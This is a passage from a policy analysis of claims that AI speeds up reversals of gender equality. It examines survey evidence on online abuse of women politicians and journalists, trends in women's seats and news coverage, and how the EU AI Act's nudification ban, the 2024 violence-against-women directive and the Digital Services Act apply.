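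These results fit Bentzen's statement that women in public roles face "higher volumes of sexualised attacks", if she is comparing them with men in the same roles. They don't support the claim that women politicians always receive more abuse of every kind. The best evidence on sexual attacks is still the audit of MEPs by Shultz and colleagues, because it didn't depend on anyone volunteering. The 46 women and four men it linked to deepfake pornography came from all the major political groups.

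### Saying less and leaving

Two of the surveys coincidentally found the same rate, 41%, of self-censorship or something like it. In the *Tipping point* survey, 41% of women said online violence had caused them to censor themselves on social media, and 19% said it had done so at work. In the *Comparative report*, 25% of women MPs said they definitely avoided some topics or restricted their political activity for fear of abuse, and another 16% answered "rather yes", for a total of 41%. The other 59% did not, or mostly did not.

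Self-censorship covers very different kinds of behaviour. A politician might delete a joke, let her staff run her Facebook page or stop talking about migration. A Czech MP said she constantly considers what to wear and what hatred her words will provoke. A German MP took detours to avoid walking to parliament by her usual route. Voters lose much more when a politician stops speaking on a subject they elected her to deal with than when she turns off comments. The surveys mostly don't separate these cases.

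The number of MPs who have considered leaving also doesn't measure how many left. In the IPU's global survey, 33 of the 115 MPs had considered avoiding public statements, 20 had considered not running for office and eight had considered resigning. These totals combine women and men. In the Dutch parliament, more than half said that violence had not led them to change their positions or censor themselves.

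The best evidence that women are becoming more cautious comes from comparing women journalists in the *Tipping point* survey with those in the 2020 survey:

| Women journalists who reported | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Online violence at work | 73% | 75% |
| Offline attacks or harassment linked to online violence | 20% | 42% |
| Censoring themselves on social media | 30% | 45% |
| Going to the police about online violence | 11% | 22% |

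The share who had experienced online violence barely changed, and the difference is not statistically significant. The other increases are significant. Posetti and colleagues describe an "escalating" crisis, and a similar number of women may now face worse abuse. But the researchers acknowledge that women may also have become more aware of the problem and more willing to report it.

The two groups of journalists could also differ. The 2020 survey had 714 answers on self-censorship and the 2025 survey had 351, and only some people took part in both. Neither was a random sample, so even a statistically significant gap could reflect differences in who responded. If journalists with the worst experiences were more likely to take part in 2025, the rates would have risen even if nothing had changed.

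Neither *Tipping point* report says how many women left their profession. The sequel quotes a journalist and community organiser who resigned in December 2023 because she couldn't cope with the pressure, and then had to live on rice porridge. According to UNESCO's report on the 2020 survey, 4% of the women journalists surveyed had quit their jobs because of online violence and 2% had left journalism altogether. Women who had left and lost touch with journalists' organisations probably did not receive the questionnaire.

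Surveys of serving MPs have the same weakness because they miss women who have already left. Parliamentary records would be a better source because they show who stood again. Researchers could compare the rates for women and men over several elections, then interview those who left. They would also need to study women who never became candidates. Zamfir (2025), in *Violence against women active in politics in the EU*, writes that violence discourages many women from entering politics, but also that women's under-representation has complex origins. The experiments described earlier found little sign that seeing abuse of politicians reduces other people's political ambition.

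### Seats, news coverage and the equality index

The table gives four long-run measures of equality at intervals of about five years.

| | About 2015 | About 2020 | Recent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's share of seats in national parliaments worldwide | 22.1% (January 2015) | 24.9% (January 2020) | 27.2% (January 2025) |
| Women's share of seats in the European Parliament after an election | 37% (2014) | 41% (2019) | 39% (2024) |
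| Women's share of people in the news worldwide | 24% (2015) | 25% (2020) | 26% (2025) |
| EU Gender Equality Index, out of 100 | 66.2 (2017 edition) | 67.9 (2020 edition) | 71.0 (2024 edition) |

By the IPU's count, women's share of seats in national parliaments has kept rising, but slightly more slowly. It rose 2.8 points in the first five years and 2.3 in the next five. The share also varies widely by region. In the IPU's March 2025 count, which Bergia and Weinberg used to weight their survey, women held about 35% of seats in the Americas, 32% in Europe and 17% in the Middle East and North Africa.

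This series responds slowly because most seats change hands only at elections. Many of the MPs in the January 2025 count won their seats before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Even if AI abuse had begun to drive women out of politics in 2023, little of the effect would appear in that count.

The European Parliament is the only clear case of a fall. Women's share of seats rose at every election from 1979 to 2019, then dropped by about two percentage points in 2024. One election is weak evidence of a trend, and the share was still higher than in 2014.

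The news figures come from the Global Media Monitoring Project (GMMP), in which volunteers record who appears in the news on one day every five years. They are the closest of the four to Bentzen's subject, the information space. Women made up 17% of the people in newspaper, television and radio news in 1995 and 24% in 2010. Progress had nearly stopped by then, more than a decade before generative AI became popular. The Council of Europe's *Women in Media and artificial intelligence* gives a similar but undated figure for Europe, about a quarter.

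A one-point change between two rounds of the GMMP means very little, because one large story, such as a war or a pandemic, can change who appears in the news on the day monitored, and the participating countries vary. The figures rule out a collapse in women's presence in traditional news but not a small fall or rise. They also leave out most of what people see on social media and in chatbot answers, where AI would have its most direct effects.

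The Gender Equality Index, published by the European Institute for Gender Equality (EIGE), combines statistics on work, money, knowledge, time, power and health. EIGE changed the method for the 2025 edition. The EU's score in that edition was 63.4, nearly eight points lower than a year earlier, but the two scores aren't comparable because they use different indicators. When EIGE recalculated earlier years with the new method, the score had risen by about ten points since 2010. The older editions in the table aren't perfectly comparable either, since those of 2017 and 2020 included the United Kingdom.

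The index also lags behind events, as each edition relies mostly on data from one or two years earlier. Because it is an average, it could rise while women's position in one area gets worse, for example if gains in employment outweighed a decline in online safety.

The European Parliamentary Research Service digest on women in power says progress in reducing the pay gap between women and men is "slow", which is a reasonable cause for complaint but not a reversal of earlier gains.

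These measures do not rule out reversals elsewhere. Some countries have restricted abortion, and Afghanistan has excluded women from most of public life, but AI did not cause the Taliban's return. Posetti and colleagues cite a 2025 UN report in which nearly a quarter of member states named a backlash against gender equality as an obstacle to carrying out their commitments to women. This is evidence that governments see a backlash, but it relies on their own accounts and does not measure how much AI contributed. Bentzen's phrase "across societies, across policy areas and across the world" would be accurate only if reversals were much more widespread than those in the table.

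### Attitudes by age and sex

Attitudes could worsen before statistics on seats or pay do, especially among young people who spend a lot of time online. The European Parliament's press kit *International Women Day* reports results from an EU survey in February 2024. Respondents were asked whether women who share their opinions on social media should accept that they will receive sexist, demeaning or abusive replies. The table shows how many disagreed.

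| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 24 | 83% | 66% |
| Aged over 54 | 73% | 72% to 73% |

Older women and men gave almost the same answers, but young women were 17 points more likely to disagree than young men. This could be because feeds and chatbots are turning young men against women's equality, or because young men have always been more tolerant of online abuse and become less so as they grow older. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations. Researchers would need to have asked people of the same ages the same question in earlier years, such as 2014 and 2019.

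Young people were not always more prejudiced. The survey also asked whether a woman who shares an intimate picture with someone is partly responsible if it later appears online without her consent. Across the EU, 43% agreed and 53% disagreed. Disagreement was highest among people aged 18 to 24 (62%) and lowest among those over 54 (47%), so these answers do not support the idea that the generation most exposed to AI has the worst attitudes. Countries differed even more than age groups, with agreement reaching 74% in Latvia.

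### What would show that AI sped up a reversal

To accelerate a reversal, AI would have to make an existing decline steeper. The figures for national parliaments and the news show no decline. In the European Parliament, women's share rose until 2019, so the fall in 2024 may be the start of a reversal but can't yet be an accelerating one. The weaker claim that AI has slowed progress fits the figures more easily, but it is harder to test because it depends on how fast progress would have been without AI.

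The surveys and statistics above weren't designed to separate AI from other causes, so they don't test the causal claim. The *Tipping point* comparison has only two dates, 2020 and 2025, so it can't show whether self-censorship rose before or after generative AI became popular. Abuse was common long before then. Bergia and Weinberg cite a 2010 study in which 81% of 239 British MPs had experienced intrusive or aggressive behaviour. They list several possible reasons for a recent rise, including divisive politics, falling trust in institutions, crises and social media. The evidence for a rise is mostly opinion. IPU (2026) reported "a worrying rise" in intimidation, but the IPU asked MPs once whether they thought violence had increased and did not measure it at two points in time.

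Social media feeds have used AI to rank posts for well over a decade, so social media is a rival explanation only if "AI" means generative AI. If Bentzen also uses "AI" to mean ranking software, she can count much of the harm from social media as harm from AI, but then the acceleration should have begun in the 2010s.

When seats move between parties, women's share can change without any woman withdrawing. If women hold half of a left-wing party's seats and a quarter of a right-wing party's, a shift of a tenth of all seats in parliament from the left-wing party to the right-wing one lowers women's share by 2.5 points. That is slightly more than the drop in the European Parliament in 2024, when right-wing parties gained seats. Women's share of the Bundestag, Germany's lower house, fell further well before generative AI, from about 37% after the 2013 election to 31% after the 2017 one, when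 two parties with few women entered parliament. It recovered to 35% in 2021, then fell to just under 33% in 2025.

Differences between countries don't follow the reported level of abuse either. Czechia elected a record number of women in 2025, although 98% of the women MPs surveyed there had experienced online violence. According to the *Comparative report*, this was largely because voters used preference votes to move women up the party lists. In Hungary, where the reported rate of online violence was slightly lower, women held only 15.6% of the seats. Election rules and party decisions seem to matter more than abuse in these two cases, though abuse may still have kept some Czech women from standing.

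Authoritarian politics could both reverse women's gains and increase AI abuse. According to the European Parliament briefing of March 2026, a backlash against women's rights accompanies a global wave of "autocratisation" (a shift towards authoritarian rule). A government that wants women out of public life may close women's organisations and also pay for AI-generated attacks on their leaders. Women would then lose earlier gains in the countries with the most AI abuse, even if the attacks themselves had no effect.

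Journalists in particular may avoid controversial subjects for economic reasons, whether or not anyone abuses them online. A reporter may fear losing her job, for example, or her newspaper may have cut its legal budget. *Tipping point* asked women how they had reacted to online violence, which should exclude such cases, but people often have several reasons for being careful and may not know which one matters most.

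A good test would compare places with more and less exposure to AI abuse, before and after it arrived. Suppose fake nudes of women candidates circulate in some towns but not in others. In the affected towns, women's share of candidates rose by 2 points at the last election before the fakes and fell by 1 point at the next, a change of −3. In the other towns, it rose by 2 points and then by 1, a change of −1. The estimated effect of the fakes is the difference between these changes:

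effect = (−3) − (−1) = −2 percentage points

This calculation removes anything that affected all the towns equally, such as a national economic crisis. It works only if women's share would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the fakes, which may not be true because attackers might choose towns where politics is already hostile to women. Researchers could check whether women's share changed by similar amounts in both groups at several earlier elections. They could also study a sudden drop in the supply of fakes that had nothing to do with local politics. Possible examples are the restrictions on Grok in January 2026 and the EU's ban on nudification tools in December. If fake images discourage women from standing, such a drop should make more women willing to run, especially where the tools were most popular.

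Researchers could run a smaller test in the European Parliament by checking, at the next election in 2029, whether the 46 women in the audit by Shultz and colleagues are less likely to stand again than other women MEPs. They would need to compare women of similar age, party and prominence. Prominence matters because the audit found that exposure rises with visibility, and well-known politicians may have more reason to stay or better jobs to go to. With only 46 women, researchers could detect a large difference but would probably miss a small one.

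## Which EU rules apply, and what they leave out

The EU's digital rules, with which Bentzen ends her summary for EPRS, cover her claims very unevenly.

| Claim | Main EU rules | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes it easier to create fake sexual images | AI Act ban on the tools; 2024 directive on violence against women | The ban applies; governments have until June 2027 to pass the criminal laws |
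| AI enables manipulation and influence campaigns | AI Act ban on manipulative AI; labels for deepfakes; Digital Services Act (DSA); sanctions | All apply, but hidden foreign operators can ignore most of them |
| AI amplifies gender bias | AI Act rules on high-risk uses such as hiring; DSA | The hiring rules start in December 2027; no rule sets a standard for how AI portrays women |
| AI speeds up reversals of equality | None directly | A fall in women's share of seats or news coverage breaks no EU law |

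### The ban on nudification tools

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI systems, has banned AI that makes non-consensual intimate material. The ban was largely a response to the Grok scandal. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* credits the scandal and a coalition of 57 MEPs, and reports that the Parliament's centre-right and centre-left reached a deal on 11 March. A day earlier, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI companies see sexual-deepfakes ban now added to EU countries’ position*, reported that national governments had added a ban at the last minute to their own draft of a package to simplify the AI Act before an August deadline. They did so after France, Spain, Germany and Slovakia threatened to block the package. In comments to the Council of the EU, Finland objected that new prohibitions could delay the package, while Ireland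 supported adding one.

The final text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adds two items to Article 5, the AI Act's list of banned practices. One covers AI that generates child sexual abuse material. The other covers AI that creates or alters realistic pictures, video or audio to show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent".

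Under the wording the European Union adopted, a company breaks the rule if it offers a system whose purpose is to make this material, such as a website that promises to undress anyone in an uploaded photograph. It also breaks the rule if it offers a general-purpose tool that lacks adequate safeguards and makes such material foreseeably and repeatedly, without significant technical changes. A chatbot that draws nudes of real women on request would therefore break the rule, but one that nearly always refuses probably would not.

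The regulation's preamble mentions safeguards such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering both prompts and finished pictures, and detecting abuse. A tool designed to make nudes also needs a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown.

It is less clear how well the safeguards have to work. Article 5 requires them to "reliably prevent" the material, but the preamble also accepts measures that "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of it, provided they match the state of the art. A chatbot that blocks 99.9% of a million requests for fake nudes still fulfils 1,000, which may be a sufficient reduction but is hardly reliable prevention. The difference matters even for careful companies, because users can get round the filters of OpenAI and Google, according to Koever (2026) in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, a guide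 for the German news site netzpolitik.org.

The Commission may clarify this in its guidelines. It published a draft when the ban began and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, according to its 2 December press release, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. Courts will make the final decision, because Commission guidelines don't bind them.

The ban also covers people who deliberately use AI to make this material, but probably not those who do so privately. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended act, reproduces an exemption for individuals who use AI in "a purely personal non-professional activity". A man who makes a fake nude of a colleague at home therefore seems to fall outside the ban, although the company that supplied the tool is still covered. Someone who makes such pictures for sale probably can't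 rely on the exemption.

Fines under the AI Act can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones. The upper estimate in the analysis that Wired reported works out at about $424,000 a year per nudification site. If each site is a separate small company, the maximum fine would be less than $30,000, which an operator might treat as a business expense. Orders to take a service off the market could therefore matter more than fines.

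### What the ban doesn't cover

The ban would probably not have stopped many of the Grok pictures that led to it. The preamble limits "intimate parts" to the genitals, pubic area and anus, and to exposed buttocks or female breasts. It expressly excludes realistic pictures of partly naked people that show none of these. A fake picture of a woman in an ordinary bikini is therefore outside the ban unless it shows sexually explicit activity. The published counts of Grok's images don't separate such pictures from more explicit ones, so they can't be used to work out how many the ban would have covered.

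The ban also doesn't cover cartoonish pictures, or changes to an existing intimate picture that don't expose more of the body or alter the sexual activity shown. For example, if an abuser uses AI to brighten a real nude photograph and add a woman's name, this part of the AI Act doesn't apply, no matter how much harm posting it causes.

Models that people can download and run themselves are harder to control. Koever reports a warning from AlgorithmWatch that holding developers of open models liable for every conceivable misuse would paralyse research and leave the market to a few large companies. The regulation partly meets this objection, because how a developer releases a model is one factor in deciding what corrections are reasonable. According to Koever, someone who removes the safeguards from an open model becomes responsible for the altered version. This seems fair to the original developer,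 but authorities would have to identify that person, who may have uploaded the model anonymously. This problem would come up often, because many downloadable models of particular people already exist.

### The first days of the ban

The widely repeated finding that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites remained online comes from one analysis. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026), an article for the news site Indicator, reported that the nine were accessible from Germany and Italy on the morning of 2 December. Mantzarlis wrote it with Benjamin Shultz, the first author of the audit of MEPs. That afternoon, a press release from Austria's Green party (Grüne, 2026) credited the analysis to Indicator and the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, which had published the audit. *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026)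 reports that Green MEPs commissioned the research. The MEPs had been campaigning for stronger enforcement and so had an interest in the result, but anyone can check whether a website loads.

According to Mantzarlis, the websites received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October and more than 38 million worldwide. The main safeguard appeared to be a box or pop-up asking users to confirm that they had consent. The journalists tested ten sites with a photorealistic picture of someone who didn't exist, to avoid undressing a real person. None of the sites rejected it because of its content. Eight began to undress the person without payment, and six showed a nude result for free.

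This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the sites would do the same to a real person. The ban doesn't cover pictures of invented people, and a site could in theory have accepted the picture for that reason. The test therefore doesn't establish Grüne's claim that none of the sites had effective safeguards. Mantzarlis proposes giving regulators full access to how the sites process pictures, or a legal way to test the sites with photographs that real people have donated.

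The one site that seemed to have closed was governed by Estonian law, according to NewsIreland.EU. This would be expected if the ban mainly affected operators inside the EU, but a single closure could have other causes. The count was also taken on the first day, before any authority could have finished a case. Traffic figures for the following months will be a better test, especially if they include new sites that replace the old ones.

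A week before the ban, another press release, Grüne (2026), said three member states still lacked the basis for enforcing it. Austria, one of the three, had not named an authority, although the deadline passed in August 2025. Germany gave enforcement to its network regulator, which has received more than 40 new posts for its AI work, according to Koever. In a letter, 81 MEPs asked the Commission to enforce the ban from the first day rather than wait for complaints. National authorities are the main enforcers, but the Commission's AI Office is responsible for some systems.

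The Commission began with companies that may help people find the tools. Under the DSA, it asked Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta whether nudification apps were available or spreading on their services, whether they had properly assessed the risk of fuelling gender-based violence, and what they were doing to prevent it. The answers can lead to a formal investigation, though the request itself isn't an accusation. There is specific evidence about Meta, where Mantzarlis found advertisements for the platform behind one of the websites.

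Other suppliers are harder to reach. The websites also depend on Cloudflare, which wasn't among the companies the Commission said it had questioned. Shultz and colleagues want legal duties for payment companies, hosts and the firms that register web addresses, and they want search engines to remove every result for a website once authorities have seized it. These measures could hurt an offshore site even if its owner ignored EU regulators and was never found, because the site would lose customers and income.

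### When someone shares a fake image

The AI Act mainly regulates companies, so punishing a person who spreads a fake nude is a matter for criminal law. The EU's 2024 directive on violence against women sets minimum rules for this. In *The EU must mainstream gender in AI policy*, a commentary for the Brussels think tank European Policy Centre, Henkemeier and Goodger (2026) write that the directive "criminalised non-consensual AI-generated deepfakes" in 2024. But a directive only obliges governments to pass laws, and they have until 14 June 2027 to do so. Until then, a victim depends on her country's existing law.

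The directive also covers fewer deepfakes than their sentence suggests. It requires governments to make it a crime to:

- make genuine sexual or intimate pictures of a person accessible to the public without consent
- create or alter pictures so that a person appears to be engaged in sexually explicit activities, then make them accessible to the public without consent
- threaten to do either of these things in order to coerce someone.

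For the first two offences, the conduct must also be likely to cause the person serious harm. The maximum sentence must be at least one year in prison.

Suppose a student makes a fake sexual picture of a classmate. He hasn't committed this offence if he keeps it on his phone, and he probably hasn't if he sends it to one friend. If he posts it in a group chat with 200 members, he probably has, because the preamble treats material as public if it can reach a number of people. In any of these cases, he could argue that serious harm was unlikely, perhaps because the picture was obviously fake, and the prosecutor would have to show otherwise. Requiring proof that serious harm was likely keeps trivial cases out of criminal courts, but it could also force a victim to describe her distress in public.

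A fake nude that shows no sexual activity may not be covered either. The offence on genuine pictures mentions "intimate parts", while the one on fabricated pictures mentions only sexually explicit activities. The directive sets a minimum, so governments can close this gap, and some may prefer to make lack of consent sufficient for an offence.

The directive is also relevant to Bentzen's concern about women in public life. It requires governments to criminalise some kinds of online stalking and harassment, and public incitement to violence or hatred based on gender. Judges must be able to treat an offence as aggravated if the victim is a politician, a journalist or a human rights defender. But these rules don't help much if the police can't identify the attacker, as in most of the cases described earlier.

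Victims also need a picture removed quickly, whether or not the police find its maker. Shultz and colleagues point out that the DSA and EU data protection law set no fixed deadline for removal, while new rules in the United States and Britain require platforms to remove such images within 48 hours. The EU system also relies on victims to find and report the pictures. The DSA gives priority to reports from "trusted flaggers", independent organisations with expertise in illegal content, but Henkemeier and Goodger wrote in March 2026 that six member states still had none.

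### What large platforms have to assess

The DSA's strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They have to assess the "systemic risks" their services create at least once a year, and also before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. They must then take reasonable steps to reduce the risks. The law lists gender-based violence among them, along with illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections and public debate. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

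This system is weak because each company makes the first assessment of its own risks. Vergnolle found that none of X's three published annual reports mentioned Grok as a risk. She argues that X should have included it, because each of the three versions of Grok is either part of X's service or a related system. Most of the period the reports cover was probably before the surge of sexualised pictures, but Grok had already been part of X for some time and had been undressing women in pictures on request since at least May 2025.

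X's reports did discuss child sexual abuse material. Vergnolle writes that one called it a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread as a "low risk item". She attributes such judgements partly to a narrow idea of child protection, which focused on verifying ages and keeping children off the platform. Those measures don't protect a child whose photograph someone else uploads.

The Commission's investigation into Grok on X, which began in January, had produced no decision by early December. The case concerns whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service. It is separate from the €120 million fine that the Commission imposed on X in December 2025 for misleading blue check marks, an inadequate database of advertisements, and obstacles to researchers who wanted public data. That fine came weeks before the surge and did not concern sexual images, but it is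 indirectly relevant because better access to data would help researchers count such images.

The Commission has also acted on recommendation systems. On 6 November 2026 it told TikTok to change its main feed because of a "rabbit hole effect" (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed*, 2026). The Commission was concerned that the feed could expose children and vulnerable users to harmful content. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate".

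This isn't a ruling that TikTok promotes misogyny. But tests of feeds using invented users found a similar effect for misogynistic videos. If TikTok weakened that effect for all harmful content, boys who had watched a few such videos would probably be shown fewer afterwards than they are now. The change wouldn't reduce the number of these videos people upload.

### Labels and foreign influence

The AI Act also requires companies whose systems generate pictures, sound, video or text to mark the output as artificial in a way that software can detect. Organisations and people who use AI professionally to make a deepfake must tell the audience that it is artificial. They must also label AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

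These duties began on 2 August 2026, though the marking duty was delayed until 2 December for systems already on the market. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, says the delay didn't apply to deepfake labels. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act Commission confirms transparency code of practice as adequate*. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* says that signing it is optional, but that companies that don't sign may face closer scrutiny.

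Labels are most useful against honest mistakes. A newspaper that receives a picture from a reader can check it for a mark, and a campaign team that makes a satirical video has to tell viewers it is artificial. The operators of Storm-1516 have no reason to label a fake video of Maia Sandu, and they can use an open model that adds no mark or try to remove the mark. An unlabelled fake could also look more credible if people come to expect a label on everything artificial.

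Disclosing that a nude image is fake doesn't address the harm, because the harm doesn't depend on deceiving anyone. When the nudification ban began, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, similarly said that transparency about such images, or removing them after the harm was done, was "not nearly enough".

The AI Act also bans AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm. This is the closest match to Bentzen's phrase "behavioural manipulation", but it is hard to apply because an authority would have to show that the system impaired people's ability to make an informed decision, that they decided differently as a result, and that significant harm was at least reasonably likely. A related ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities covers those due to age, disability and social or economic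 situation, but not gender.

The EU has no general ban on foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI). Its main measures are exposing campaigns, including through the EEAS threat reports, sharing warnings between governments, putting pressure on platforms and imposing sanctions. Under the DSA, large platforms must assess risks to elections and public debate. A code of conduct on disinformation adds commitments, although X left its predecessor in 2023. EU rules on political advertising bar foreign sponsors from buying ads in the three months before a vote, but they don't stop campaigns from spreading free posts through fake accounts.

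Sanctions can freeze a person's assets in the EU and bar them from entering it. In December 2025 the EU sanctioned John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow whom it linked to Storm-1516. Sanctions may make it harder for operators to use European banks and companies, but someone who stays in Russia can keep publishing. None of these measures is specific to women. They apply equally to a sexual story about Sandu and a false claim about Armenia's prime minister. That seems reasonable as long as analysts don't overlook sexual material because it looks less political.

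### Stereotypes outside hiring

No EU rule requires a chatbot or image generator to portray women and men in any particular proportion. The AI Act treats some uses of AI as high-risk, including hiring, education and border control. From 2 December 2027, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps*, companies that supply systems for these uses will have to examine their data for bias and take steps to prevent and correct it. These requirements will apply to a tool that ranks job applicants, but not to a general image generator that draws 83 men among 100 scientists. Employers already have to obey equal treatment laws, whether or not they use AI.

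Regulation 2026/1744 addresses bias in other systems only by letting companies process some sensitive personal data to detect and correct it, under strict conditions. It states that this "does not create any obligation" to do so. Companies didn't need this permission to compare women and men, because EU data protection law doesn't class a person's sex as sensitive data. The change could help them find biases against particular groups of women, such as Black or disabled women, because data on ethnicity and health are sensitive.

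Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have to assess systemic risks under a different part of the AI Act. Their code of practice lists harmful manipulation among the risks they must always consider. Henkemeier and Goodger object that it doesn't list gender-based discrimination or violence. Developers have to consider effects on discrimination and fundamental rights, but they decide for themselves whether these amount to a systemic risk. Nobody outside the company checks that decision until the AI Office reviews the company's report.

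The DSA could also apply, because the harm to fundamental rights it covers includes discrimination. If an image search engine with more than 45 million EU users consistently made women look younger than men, the Commission could ask whether the company had assessed the effect. But the duty to assess and address such risks applies only to designated services and their features. It doesn't require a company to reach a set result, and the Commission would have to choose a baseline for comparison.

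Older equality law doesn't fill the gap. A 2004 directive bans sex discrimination in access to goods and services, so a company can't refuse to sell women a chatbot subscription, but it expressly excludes media and advertising content. A separate law on audiovisual media prohibits television and video advertisements that promote sex discrimination. That ban could cover an AI-generated advertisement, but not the tool that made it.

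Henkemeier and Goodger want EU institutions to consider gender whenever they write digital rules, including technical standards for detecting bias. This is more practical than a rule on how women should appear. A standard could require developers to test common prompts in several languages and publish the results with a stated baseline. Users could then choose a less skewed product, and researchers could check whether an update had made the bias worse. A quota for pictures would require someone to decide whether an image of "an engineer" should reflect today's workforce, an equal society or the user's own country. A developer could also meet it by adding women to every picture, including scenes from history where only men were present.

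### New bans or better enforcement

Vergnolle asks whether the EU needed new provisions when it could have enforced existing ones more vigorously. Her argument is strong for the platform X, because the DSA already required it to deal with illegal content and gender-based violence, and the Commission could have acted on Grok without changing the AI Act. A new ban doesn't help if authorities are reluctant to use their powers against a large company.

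The argument is weaker for nudification websites. They are usually too small for the DSA's strictest duties, and Shultz and colleagues argue that the older rules work only after the harm has occurred. Michael McNamara, one of the two MEPs who led the Parliament's work on the ban, argued for the new approach by saying that the EU was "stopping it at source" (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). The ban also lets authorities act against a tool because of what it is made to do, without first finding a victim who is willing to complain.

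But McNamara's description was premature, given the nine sites that stayed online. The ban adds a power that the DSA didn't provide, but it will stop little until authorities use it against operators who don't comply voluntarily. Vergnolle's point about enforcement therefore applies to the ban as well as the DSA.

### Free expression and American pressure

Critics of the DSA, including the US government, argue that it leads to censorship. "Systemic risk" is a vague term, and a company that could be fined 6% of its turnover may remove lawful posts to be safe. The term "gendered disinformation" makes the problem worse because it can cover harsh opinions about a woman politician as well as false statements. A rule requiring platforms to suppress gendered disinformation would encourage politicians to report their critics.

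Defenders reply that the DSA doesn't make any new kind of speech illegal and lists freedom of expression among the rights platforms must protect when they assess risks. It also gives users ways to challenge a removal. The harder cases concern recommendations. A video arguing that women are unfit for public office is lawful in most circumstances, and the DSA doesn't require TikTok to delete it. The Commission might still expect TikTok not to show 50 such videos in a row to a 13-year-old. Whether people see this as interference or consumer protection depends on whether they consider a feed the platform's own speech or a product feature.

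The objection is much weaker against the nudification ban, which applies only to realistic intimate depictions of identifiable people who haven't consented. The ban doesn't cover cartoons, nude art that doesn't realistically depict an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity, or medical images made with consent. The main risk is that cautious companies will block more than the law requires, such as pictures for sex education or an adult performer's edits of her own photographs. Proving consent reliably might also require people to show identification to a website they have good reason to distrust.

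A 48-hour deadline for removals would carry a similar risk, because platforms with little time to check may delete anything that someone reports. But that risk is easier to justify for intimate images than for political arguments, because platforms can restore a lawful picture they removed by mistake, while a woman can't make people forget a fake nude that stayed up for a month.

Sanctions raise a more serious concern because governments can impose them without a trial. On the day it sanctioned Dougan, the EU also sanctioned Jacques Baud, a retired Swiss colonel whom it accused of acting as a mouthpiece for Russian propaganda. Repeating a government's arguments under one's own name, even if they are false, is much closer to ordinary speech than running a network of fake news websites, which is deceptive whatever the websites publish.

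Vergnolle writes that European regulators face "intense pressure" from the US administration to scale back enforcement of the DSA. American officials condemned the December 2025 fine on X as an attack on American companies. Later that month, the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, accusing them of pressing platforms to censor American views. They included Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had promoted the DSA, and the two leaders of HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse. The head of CCDH, which soon afterwards produced the most quoted estimate of Grok's images, was also barred.

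Despite the pressure, the Commission opened the Grok investigation a month later and acted against Apple, Google and Meta in December 2026. The pressure may still have made officials slower or more cautious, but the lack of a decision on Grok after ten months is weak evidence of that. The Commission's first DSA case against X opened in December 2023, and it took two years to impose the €120 million fine, which covered only part of that case.
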